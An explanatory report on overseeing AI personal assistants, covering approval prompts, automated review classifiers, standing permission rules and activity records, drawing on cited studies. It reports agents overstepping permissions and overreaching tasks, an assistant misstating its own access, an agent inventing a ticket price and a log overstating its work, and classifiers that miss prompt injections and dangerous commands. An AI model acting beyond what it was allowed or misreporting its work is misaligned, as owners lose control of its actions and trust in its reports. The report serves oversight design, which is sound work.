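The tasks also differ from Dana's. A programmer has to work out what a line of code will do, whereas Dana would recognise a client's name at once. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study judged everyday office actions and refused 45% of the unsafe ones, even with the short description. But that study included many unsafe actions, and the owner of a personal assistant that mostly behaves well would have much less reason to stay alert. Neither experiment is therefore enough to estimate what share of unsafe actions Dana would catch.

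Anthropic backs up its experiment with real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so there may have been more to damage in the manual sessions. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary ones go wrong.

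Many people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 incidents to automatic approval, which some users had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

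### How practitioners decide

To learn how people handle approval requests from AI agents at work, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Almost half of these respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also admitted becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee explained that the agent stops saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

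About three-quarters of them look harder at requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This kind of skimming can work if dangerous requests look unusual, but it fails when the harmful part is in an ordinary-looking attachment. Many people also look at only one part of the prompt, with 31.8% checking which file it names and a quarter focusing on the command or title. Dana would catch the mistake in her email only if she happened to look at the attachment.

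Nearly all respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, but 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They were thinking of programming agents, which seldom need a mailbox. A personal assistant can do little without email access, so its owner has usually granted it before the first approval prompt appears.

The study relies on what volunteers reported about themselves, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are, so it can't show how many dangerous requests they would have caught. But it does show why past approvals are poor evidence of what someone wants. Interviewees clicked "allow" because they were tired, rushed or used to the request. If Dana quickly approves 30 outgoing emails because she is tired, an assistant that treats those approvals as her considered wish assumes a permission she didn't mean to give.

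Salerno and colleagues propose that a prompt should show whether and how the owner can undo the action, with stronger warnings for actions she can't reverse. Today, a prompt to delete a file may look the same whether she can restore the file from a backup or is deleting the only copy.

### How automated review works

In *automated review*, a second model decides in place of the owner whether an action may go ahead. Meta's Sentinel does this for Muse, and Codex has a similar feature. Anthropic has described its own version, auto mode, in enough detail to trace how it handles an action.

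The program applies fixed rules before it sends anything to the second model. In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, it allows actions that only read information. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because a programmer can restore earlier versions. It applies narrow permissions that the user has set but suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because these would let the most damaging commands skip the review.

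Everything else goes to the second model, the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same material before deciding. This second step cut the share of harmless actions it blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

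The classifier checks the action against more than 20 rules, such as those against causing irreversible loss or sending internal data outside. It then checks whether any exceptions apply and whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic instructs it to read authorisation narrowly, so "clean up old branches" does not permit the agent to delete every old version of the code on a shared server. A separate scanner looks for prompt injections in what the agent reads and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

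When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Only repeated blocks trigger this fallback, so the user isn't asked to review a harmful action that the classifier wrongly allows. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, the classifier's rules never permit approval. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or do it herself.

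In Anthropic's March test, the classifier allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. That is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Dana's assistant could fail in the same way. If she wrote "sort out the Denver expenses", a reviewer might take this as permission to submit the claim when she only wanted the receipts in order.

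Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. On October 22 it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow a week later. The company says the data in its article cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer handles mail, calendars and purchases.

Programming is in some ways the easier case, because much of the work happens in files whose earlier versions can be restored, whereas Dana can't take back an email once it reaches the venue. The reviewer may also lack the information it needs. If it has access to the name of the attachment, attendees.csv, but not its contents, it can't detect that the email reveals 14 phone numbers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, their own monitor caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 60% without its record of which files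 came from which.

### The case for it and the objections

The main argument for automated review is that it does not become laxer with repetition. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Automated review also spares the owner dozens of interruptions and lets the assistant continue while she is away. Anthropic also reports that its business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose it may already have been more productive.

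In his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for confirmation do not lead to safe behaviour. But Willison, an independent programmer who has long written about prompt injection, points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode would have let through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

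Those claims rest on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance in that test came from the models themselves. Outside researchers have since reported attacks that auto mode missed (recounted in Cornelißen, 2026, *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*).

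It can also be hard for owners to tell when an agent will ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot they chose "Needs approval", which suggests that Claude will ask before acting. Claude created an email draft without asking, and when asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They could prevent this only by withdrawing Claude's access to the tool. A draft does little harm, but an owner who has chosen that setting will assume that Claude hasn't acted if it hasn't asked.

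Automated review also takes decisions away from the owner. Michael and Roesner found that Codex let users switch its reviewer on or off, but only for all the tools in a session at once. Dana might let a reviewer handle her file searches but still want to approve every client message herself.

Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses auto mode for all the code he writes. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review before it goes out. Kai is a single satisfied customer in promotional material, but his exception applies to much of a personal assistant's work, because most of Dana's emails go to other people under her name.

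## How standing permissions are granted, shown and revoked

Kai has to remember to leave auto mode before each review goes out. He could avoid this with a *standing rule*, a permission the owner sets in advance for a kind of action, usually to "allow", "ask" or "never". Dana might let her assistant accept team meetings, have it ask before it writes to a client, and forbid it to delete anything permanently.

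A user's standing rule protects her only if she states it, software turns it into something it can check, and some part of the system then stops actions that break it. Michael and Roesner compared how 21 systems, nearly all research proposals from 2024 to 2026, handle these steps.

### Stating a rule

Five of the 21 systems predict what to permit from the owner's request and the circumstances, without ever asking her for a rule. Six let her write rules in plain language, and five offer a fixed list of options, like the "always", "once" and "never" of a phone's permission settings. One system offers both. The others need more technical input, such as labels that mark data as public or private, or in one case program code.

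A fixed list is quick to fill in but can't express a limit such as "only my team's meetings". Plain language can, but it can be ambiguous. If Dana writes "don't email clients at the weekend", it is unclear whether the assistant may answer a client who sends an urgent question on Saturday. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) handles this by showing the owner how her request has been translated into a formal permission. If she asks for the assistant to have access to her July calendar so that it can see her schedule, a language model turns this into a permission for one type of data and one type of action, which she can correct before it takes effect. When the system later refuses an action, it shows which permission is missing.

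Many standing rules begin when someone clicks "Always allow" in an approval prompt, often just to dismiss it. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 13 of their 16 participants normally used the button this way. In the ordinary design they tested, the click gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. If Dana clicked "Always allow" on an email to the workshop venue, her assistant could then email anyone.

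Their alternative, ConLeash, limits each "Always allow" to a stated boundary, which for Dana could be emails to that venue. Participants used the button more often with ConLeash, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. The study covered nine short tasks, so it can't show how well such boundaries fit after several months. But the boundary helps even an owner who clicks without reading, because the click permits less.

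### Turning a rule into something a program can check

Dana thinks about spending money or writing to clients, but the assistant's tools have names like "events.patch". One way to connect the two is to write permission rules about consequences rather than individual tools. A single rule against deleting would then cover an email, a file and a calendar entry, even if each tool comes from a different company.

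Yan used four such categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The first three depend on what an action does and the last on the data it accesses. Reading a bank statement changes nothing, for example, but the information is sensitive.

To apply these rules, Yan built a program that sits between the assistant and its tools. When the assistant first discovers a tool, a language model labels the tool's possible consequences based on its name, description and list of inputs, and the program stores the labels. Each time the assistant calls the tool, ordinary code looks up the owner's rules for those labels and allows the call, blocks it or shows the owner a prompt. If several rules apply, the code follows the strictest. If no rule applies, or the model's labels are uncertain, the owner gets a prompt.

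Yan tested the labelling on 120 tools that three people had labelled independently, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model agreed with the people on the main action for 90% of the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine its instructions, and on the complete set of actions for 69% of them.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. If Dana's assistant had 50 tools that could delete something, her "never delete" rule would leave about seven of them usable. Sending the uncertain cases to the owner reduced the misses to 11% and raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Asking the owner did not help more because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan concluded that the program was not reliable enough to serve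 as a security boundary on its own.

Better labels would still describe what a tool can do, not what a particular call does. For example, a tool that edits documents can correct a comma or erase a page. The model also relies on descriptions written by the tools' suppliers, and Yan did not test misleading ones. An assistant's maker could have people check the labels for its included mail, calendar and payment tools, as Yan did for the actions in the experiment described below. The model would then label only the unusual tools that an owner adds later.

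### Enforcing a rule outside the model

Once a rule is in a form that software can check, something other than the assistant's own model should apply it. Twelve of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey use ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time and cannot be persuaded by the wording of an email. Most of the rest use a second language model as a judge or have a model write the checking code. None of the 21 systems combines precisely defined rules and predictable enforcement with little work for the owner.

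In Meta's Muse, a separate program called Sentinel enforces permissions. Meta (2026) says in its launch statement that Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level, so that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel first looks for an existing permission that covers the action and, if there is none, asks the owner, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, said that Muse can't override Sentinel.

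A permission check on all outgoing traffic can cover both an assistant's mail connection and its browser. In trials of commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode needed approval for every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely, so restricting the mail connection in chat mode did not restrict agent mode. A check on outgoing traffic still has to determine what each request does, because submitting a web form may run a search or buy a ticket.

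Muse's owners can also choose how often it asks. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* reports that the default is to "ask for some actions", with "always ask" as a stricter option. The default relies on Meta's software to recognise which actions carry little risk, and Engadget suggests that cautious owners switch to the stricter setting. But people quickly stop reading frequent prompts, so the stricter setting may protect them less over time. This choice doesn't affect purchases, since Meta promises in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) that Muse asks for approval every time it buys something.

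Even when permissions are perfectly enforced, an assistant can *overreach*, which means acting or using data in ways that go beyond what the owner's task called for. Several programmers told Salerno and colleagues that their agents had stayed inside the permitted workspace but done more than anyone had asked. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that a YouTuber, Matt Robb, said Muse exposed his address while handling a Facebook Marketplace task and that a buyer turned up while he was away. Meta was reportedly examining the case. An owner who wants help with a sale has to let the assistant write to buyers, so a rule about sending messages would not have protected Robb's address. He would also have needed a rule about what the messages could contain.

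### An experiment with owners' own rules

Yan tested whether people catch more overreach when they write standing rules. In August 2026, 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar, arranged a trip to the airport and, in the evening, dealt with what remained. The tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

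The first group approved or denied every action. The second group decided only about the ten actions a model had flagged beforehand. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four consequence categories before the day began. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review, then approval | Owner's own rules |
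|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action, after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts, but the time saved over the whole session was too small to distinguish from chance.

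The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 run, and their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, of which participants approved 133.

Setting a rule to "ask", the option between "allow" and "never", only postpones the decision to a moment when the owner may be less careful. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. When they had answered "never" but later set the rule to "ask", they approved the action in 24 of 56 cases.

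They also approved overreach more often than the people in the other two groups who saw exactly the same prompts:

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated review, then approval | Owner's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
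| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference probably arose because the most cautious people could choose "never", so they got no prompts to refuse. But this can't explain why the group blocked less in total, because the total includes automatic blocks. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that whatever still reaches them has passed a check. Yan's data cannot confirm this or any other explanation.

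The second group's result is relevant to the automated review described in the previous section. The reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, yet people approved 46% of those prompts. The prompts described the actions in the same words as in the other groups and gave no reason for the flag. A reason such as "You didn't ask for travel insurance" might have led more people to refuse the insurance.

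Participants in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. An owner's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that her settings work.

The study has several weaknesses. Participants spent about two minutes making decisions in one scripted, simulated day, with no real money or messages. Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more participants only for the group with rules. That group also did worst among the 94 people assigned at random, 25 points worse than the group that approved every action, but only 16 of the 94 were in it. The three designs differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan is the only author, and nobody seems to have repeated the study yet.

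People can also disagree about what counts as overreach. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport, and many owners would be glad of it. Excluding that call, people approved 32% of the overreach prompts when they decided on everything, 40% with automated review and 61% with their own rules, so the order of the groups stays the same.

### Why people refused more than in the coding study

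In Anthropic's test, professional testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when they decided on every action. Yan's study, like Hossain and colleagues', used everyday actions and had frequent violations, which probably explains part of the gap. Yan's participants also only had to judge the assistant, and they had just answered eight questions about what it should be allowed to do, five of which described actions that nobody had requested.

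The risks also differed, but that should have made Yan's participants less likely to refuse, because a sensible person might accept $12 travel insurance, while hardly anyone would knowingly let a program destroy their work.

Dana would answer her prompts over months and in the middle of other work, so her refusal rate would probably fall below 60%.

### Limits by task, amount and time

Broad categories make "ask" a reasonable choice. Three of Yan's four categories contained both wanted and unwanted actions, so "allow" would have let through the lounge pass and "never" would have blocked the ride to the airport. Breadth doesn't fully explain the choice, because 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private data, where every action was overreach. They could not know in advance that "never" would block nothing they wanted. Still, narrower rules would let an owner decide more cases beforehand.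 Axios reports that Muse's permissions can apply to a single task, service, transaction or period.

A spending limit is easy to state and check, as long as the program reads the amount in each call. It limits the size of a loss but doesn't ensure that the owner wanted the purchase. In Yan's simulated day, any limit high enough for the $35 ride would also have allowed the $25 lounge pass and the $12 insurance, which nobody wanted. A limit per purchase also needs a limit on the total, because a $50 limit permits ten purchases of $49.

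A limit by task could separate the ride from the lounge pass. Dana could allow "the flight and hotel for the Denver workshop" and nothing else. Ordinary code can compare $35 with $50 but can't tell whether travel insurance belongs to the trip, so a model has to judge that, with the same risk of error as in automated review. Combining this limit with a limit by amount makes sense, because the amount caps the damage when the model misjudges the task.

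An end date removes permissions that the owner has forgotten. If Dana lets the assistant share her location with a driver during a trip, she no longer needs that permission a month later, but a successful prompt injection could still exploit it. Meta lets Muse's owners choose how long many permissions last. Very short periods lead to more renewal prompts, which an owner may approve without reading.

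Yan suggests two ways to help owners write better rules. Before an owner chooses "ask", the interface could show typical actions that would trigger a prompt and estimate how often they would occur. If the owner has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the interface could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks about new recipients. The rule should take effect only if the owner explicitly agrees, because Salerno and colleagues' interviews suggest that repeated approvals often reflect tiredness.

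### Predicting permissions from past choices

Software could also work out the rules itself. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 Americans which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for this time only. The researchers then built a program to predict the answers. It gave a language model some of a person's earlier decisions, their age, education and attitude to privacy, and suggestions based on what people with similar histories had chosen.

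The program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that the person would have refused. If Dana would turn down 20 requests in a month, about three would go through. When the program decided only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those cases made up just 26% of requests, and the person had to decide the rest.

These figures make the program look better than it is. About 69% of the decisions in the data were permissions, so a program that allowed every request would have been right that often. With no history for a person, Wu and colleagues' program was right 66.9% of the time, although it did refuse many of the requests that the person would have refused. The researchers also scored it only on "always" and "never" answers, which left out the more than half of answers that were for one occasion only. Those are probably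 the cases in which people were least sure what they wanted.

The bigger problem is that the program learns from people who share too much. All but 3% of participants shared some data that the task did not need, so a program that predicted their choices perfectly would do the same. The program also predicts poorly for people whose choices vary. It was right only 49% of the time for one participant who shared freely in areas such as travel and health but refused in finance and shopping, which is a sensible way to protect one's money.

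*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving the user in permission decisions, using three scenarios and three simulated users. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the user's effort, but no design was best in every case. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but Yan points out that a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. Simulated users are an inexpensive way to find such problems, but they can't establish how real owners would respond.

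Wu and colleagues' results support drafting the rules from predictions and having the owner confirm each one. The draft would need little correction in areas such as entertainment, where more than 80% of their participants were entirely consistent. Dana should write the rules about client data and money herself.

### Showing and withdrawing permissions

An owner can't correct a permission that she doesn't know about, and asking the assistant is an unreliable way to find out. NDTV Profit reports that the journalist Jason Aten thought Muse had read his messages although he had not given it the necessary access on his Mac. When he asked, Muse said it was syncing the device's notifications. Meta said that Muse could not have read the messages without several explicit permissions and that Muse's explanation was wrong. The two accounts still conflict, but if Meta is right, its assistant misinformed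 an owner about its own access. Meta still tells owners that they can ask Muse what it can access. The record of approved permissions that Meta also provides is a better source, assuming it comes from the part of the system that enforces them.

A settings page can mislead users. Claude drafted an email without asking even though the setting was "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. A warning suggested that the permission would end with the task, and new sessions did start without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had the permission when reopened. The researchers could remove it only through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. Their paper cites sources read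 as late as October 2026 and mentions no fix for either problem.

Research proposals offer even less to a user who changes her mind. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw permissions, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others update their rules whenever the user allows or denies something. She can't prevent or reverse the update, so one careless click could affect what the assistant does from then on.

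Removing a permission may also fail to end the assistant's access, because another permission can cover the same data. In AC4A, an owner can have one permission for October and a broader one that includes October. If she deletes the first, the assistant can still read that month through the second. Sharma and Grossman leave it to her to notice this, though software could easily check for the overlap and warn her.

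Michael and Roesner tested whether access had been withdrawn by repeating the same request afterwards to see whether the agent failed. An owner can do the same. If Dana disconnects her mailbox and then asks for a summary of today's mail, the assistant should refuse. If it gives her a summary, it may still have access, or it may have kept a copy, because withdrawing access does not erase what the assistant has already read.

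### A permissions page for Dana

A page for Dana could look like this after her trip:

| What the assistant may do | Rule | Limits | Where the rule came from | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and calendar | Allow | Work account only | Dana, at setup | Today |
| Accept meeting invitations | Allow | Her own team, during working hours | Suggested after 12 approvals, confirmed by Dana | Yesterday |
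| Decline invitations | Ask | | Dana, after the supplier's dinner | Never |
| Email people outside the company | Ask | | Dana, at setup | Today |
| Share client contact details | Never | | Dana, after the venue email | Blocked once |
| Pay parking bills and tolls | Allow | $50 each, $150 a month | Dana, at setup | Last week |
| Book the Denver trip | Ended | $900 including the hotel, until she got home | Dana's request | Last week |
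| Buy anything else | Ask | | Default | Never |
| Delete anything permanently | Never | | Default | Never |

Dana can now see that the assistant would have asked her about a $380 parking bill. She can also see how two rules apply to the same email. The assistant has to ask before it emails the venue, but if the email includes attendees.csv, the stricter rule about client details blocks it without asking her. To apply that rule, the system must know that the file came from her client contacts.

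The page should mark the limits that depend on a model's judgement. Code can check a bill against a $50 limit, but a model may have to decide whether a payment to an unfamiliar company is for parking. If Dana knows this, she can keep the dollar limit low enough that she can accept an occasional mistake.

Before a user changes a rule, the permissions page could show how the new version would have affected last month's actions. If she is about to set all meeting invitations to "ask", the page might show that this would have led to 60 more prompts, and offer "ask only about people I haven't met", which would have led to eight. She also needs a way to make one-time exceptions for unusual cases, such as sending one client's number to a hotel, without permanently weakening the rule.

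When a user removes a permission, the permissions page should list any other rule that still gives the same access and any scheduled task that will stop working. For example, if she withdraws access to her work mail, the page could warn her that Friday's summary for the client won't go out and give her the option to write it herself.

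## Following, stopping and undoing the assistant's work

Dana's permissions let the assistant spend up to $900 on the Denver trip. It could still book the wrong hotel within that limit, so she needs to notice the mistake while it is easy to fix. Before the work starts, she can check a *plan preview*, a list of intended steps that she can change or reject. She can look at a progress display while the assistant works and read the activity record afterwards.

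### The plan preview

After Dana's request on Monday, the assistant might show her this plan:

> Check calendar. Search flights. Book flight. Reserve hotel. Message client.

She would probably approve it, because it fits any business trip, but it gives her nothing to correct. A more useful preview contains the choices the assistant has made so far:

> 1. Fly to Denver on the 13th at 6:50 a.m. and home on the 15th ($410).
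> 2. Stay two nights at a hotel ten minutes' walk from the venue ($380).
> 3. Email Maria Ortiz, your client contact, when you land.
>
> I assumed the $900 includes the hotel.
> I ruled out the evening flight on the 13th because it would bring the total to $960.
> You can cancel the flight free of charge for 24 hours, and the hotel until the 12th.

Dana can now decide that a full working day on the 13th is worth another $170, which would put her $60 over her limit. She can also tell the assistant that the client has a new contact.

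Spotting an error in a plan is harder than stating a preference. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people oversaw an assistant through six simulated tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. About half could edit the plan before the assistant started. Independently of that, half approved or corrected each step as the assistant carried it out.

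Three of the six plans contained a flaw, and people rarely noticed. For a television repair, 90% of one group and 97% of another trusted the flawed plan. For a currency exchange, the plan put two transactions into one step, although the assistant could perform only one action per step. The exchange never succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time when they could.

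Editing also made correct plans worse. On a five-point scale, the average scores of the three perfect plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In an alarm-setting task where nobody checked the individual steps, the success rate was 95% with the original plan and 75% when people could edit it. Across all six tasks, editing made no reliable difference to success but made the work more demanding and frustrating.

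The trip to Japan is most like Dana's request. Its plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the user's request, so a good plan is weak evidence of a good booking. When the assistant ran alone, 3% to 6% of the trips came out right, compared with 22% to 23% when people checked each step. In the group that controlled neither the plan nor the steps, 63% misjudged whether the result was correct.

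He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in today's assistants, and their participants had no stake in the trip. Studies in which people bring their own preferences better show what plan previews are for. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents a Microsoft research interface for an agent that uses a web browser. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve risky actions. When 12 people tried it, seven edited plans, usually to add a preference. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, which also caused the currency exchange to fail in He and colleagues' study. Three found that the agent did not adopt their changes, so a preview needs to show the revised plan before work starts.

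*Cocoa* (2024) lets the user take over individual steps from the agent. Sixteen researchers used it for their own projects and compared it with an agent in a chat window. They edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent. They spent 54% of the session reading the agent's output in the chat window but 34% in Cocoa, because they spent more of the time there correcting individual results. They found Cocoa easier to steer but rated its output no more useful.

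In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and writing. Dana might let the assistant compare flights but keep "Email Maria" for herself. The preview should let her choose for every step, since she may only discover after several trips which ones she wants to do herself.

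This suggests that a plan preview works better for steering than for catching errors. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which is also consistent with this.

### Progress while the assistant works

A useful status display shows the result of each finished step, what the assistant is doing now and where it has departed from the plan. Dana's might read "Flight booked. The hotel in your plan is full. Comparing others within three miles." She could then say that she would rather pay more for a closer hotel than take a bus. A status such as "Working on your trip" wouldn't show her whether the assistant had bought anything. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for changes to the plan to stand out more.

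A tick next to "Reserve hotel" should mean that the hotel has confirmed the room. If the assistant has only submitted the form, the display should mark the step as unconfirmed, or a failed reservation will look the same as a successful one.

Few owners will watch all of this. One Magentic-UI participant said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the 17 software developers it studied could treat live monitoring as optional, but the tasks they handed over were fairly small and easy to review afterwards. An assistant that books travel needs to get its owner's attention when something changes.

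Elapsed time can help determine when to notify the user. On a set of web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, probably because it kept trying other approaches. Times for successful and failed tasks overlapped, so slowness alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. But if a hotel search has taken three times as long as usual, the user may want to know.

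### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A website can also steer an agent towards a choice the agent's owner would reject. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation.

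The supervisors watched recordings of Operator. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it. Compared with people working alone, they avoided the manipulation more often on ten sites, equally often on four and less often on two.

Much of the credit probably belongs to Operator. In an earlier phase, Tang and colleagues had run it on the same sites without supervision. It avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself, and on those sites at least 91% of supervisors avoided them too. On the other five it stopped to ask the user, and there the results were much worse:

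| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration presented as compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

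Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so small differences mean little. But the pattern suggests that asking a person to decide helps only if she can see what is wrong. Supervisors accepted registration, for instance, because many real sites require it. An agent that stops at such a page could also tell the supervisor that it found a way to continue without an account.

Supervisors also looked at less of each page. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed false claims about the others. One approved its choice of bin bags, then revisited the site and realised they might be too small. If Dana sees only the hotel the assistant has chosen, she can make the same mistake. Showing two or three alternatives with prices would let her compare.

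The screen layout made Operator's work harder to follow. It showed Operator's text on one side and its browser on the other, and eight people described switching back and forth and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why Operator chose something. Supervisors often avoided a manipulation by abandoning the task at the first surprise. Tang and colleagues counted this as success, but it leaves the owner's task, such as booking a hotel, undone.

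### The activity record

A user who returns to a finished task depends on the activity record to see what the assistant did. A complete record can run to dozens of steps with screenshots, but a short summary can leave out the step that failed.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) shows that people easily miss errors in such records. It analyses how the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study checked the agent's work. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six, the agent had made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it couldn't find the price, and only three of those users noticed. In a pizza order, the user believed a log that recorded three items added to the cart when the cart held only two.

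The researchers then had 12 people judge finished tasks using three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 52% with a written justification linked to screenshots. They did best, at 65%, with a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

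In a final study, 12 new participants judged eight tasks each, half with the ordinary Magentic-UI log and half with a log that also had the checklist, the assumptions and links to the evidence. The new design cut the average time for correctly identifying an error from 271 to 230 seconds. People judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new design and 35 of 48 with the ordinary log. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each design. Their confidence in these mistaken judgements rose from 3.6 with the ordinary log to 4.8 with the new design, on a seven-point scale.

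The green ticks may have caused this. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. The sample is small, but the risk is clear. A record should tick a requirement only when there is evidence other than the agent's text, such as the airline's confirmation email, and otherwise leave it open.

For Dana's trip, the top of the record could look like this:

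> Trip booked: $775 of $900.
> Flight: booked at 10:31, airline reference K7QX2M. Confirmation email received.
> Hotel: **changed from your plan**, which was full. The new one is 25 minutes from the venue by bus.
> Not found: whether you can check in before 3 p.m.
> Permission used: "Book the Denver trip", from your request on Monday.
> Show all 46 steps

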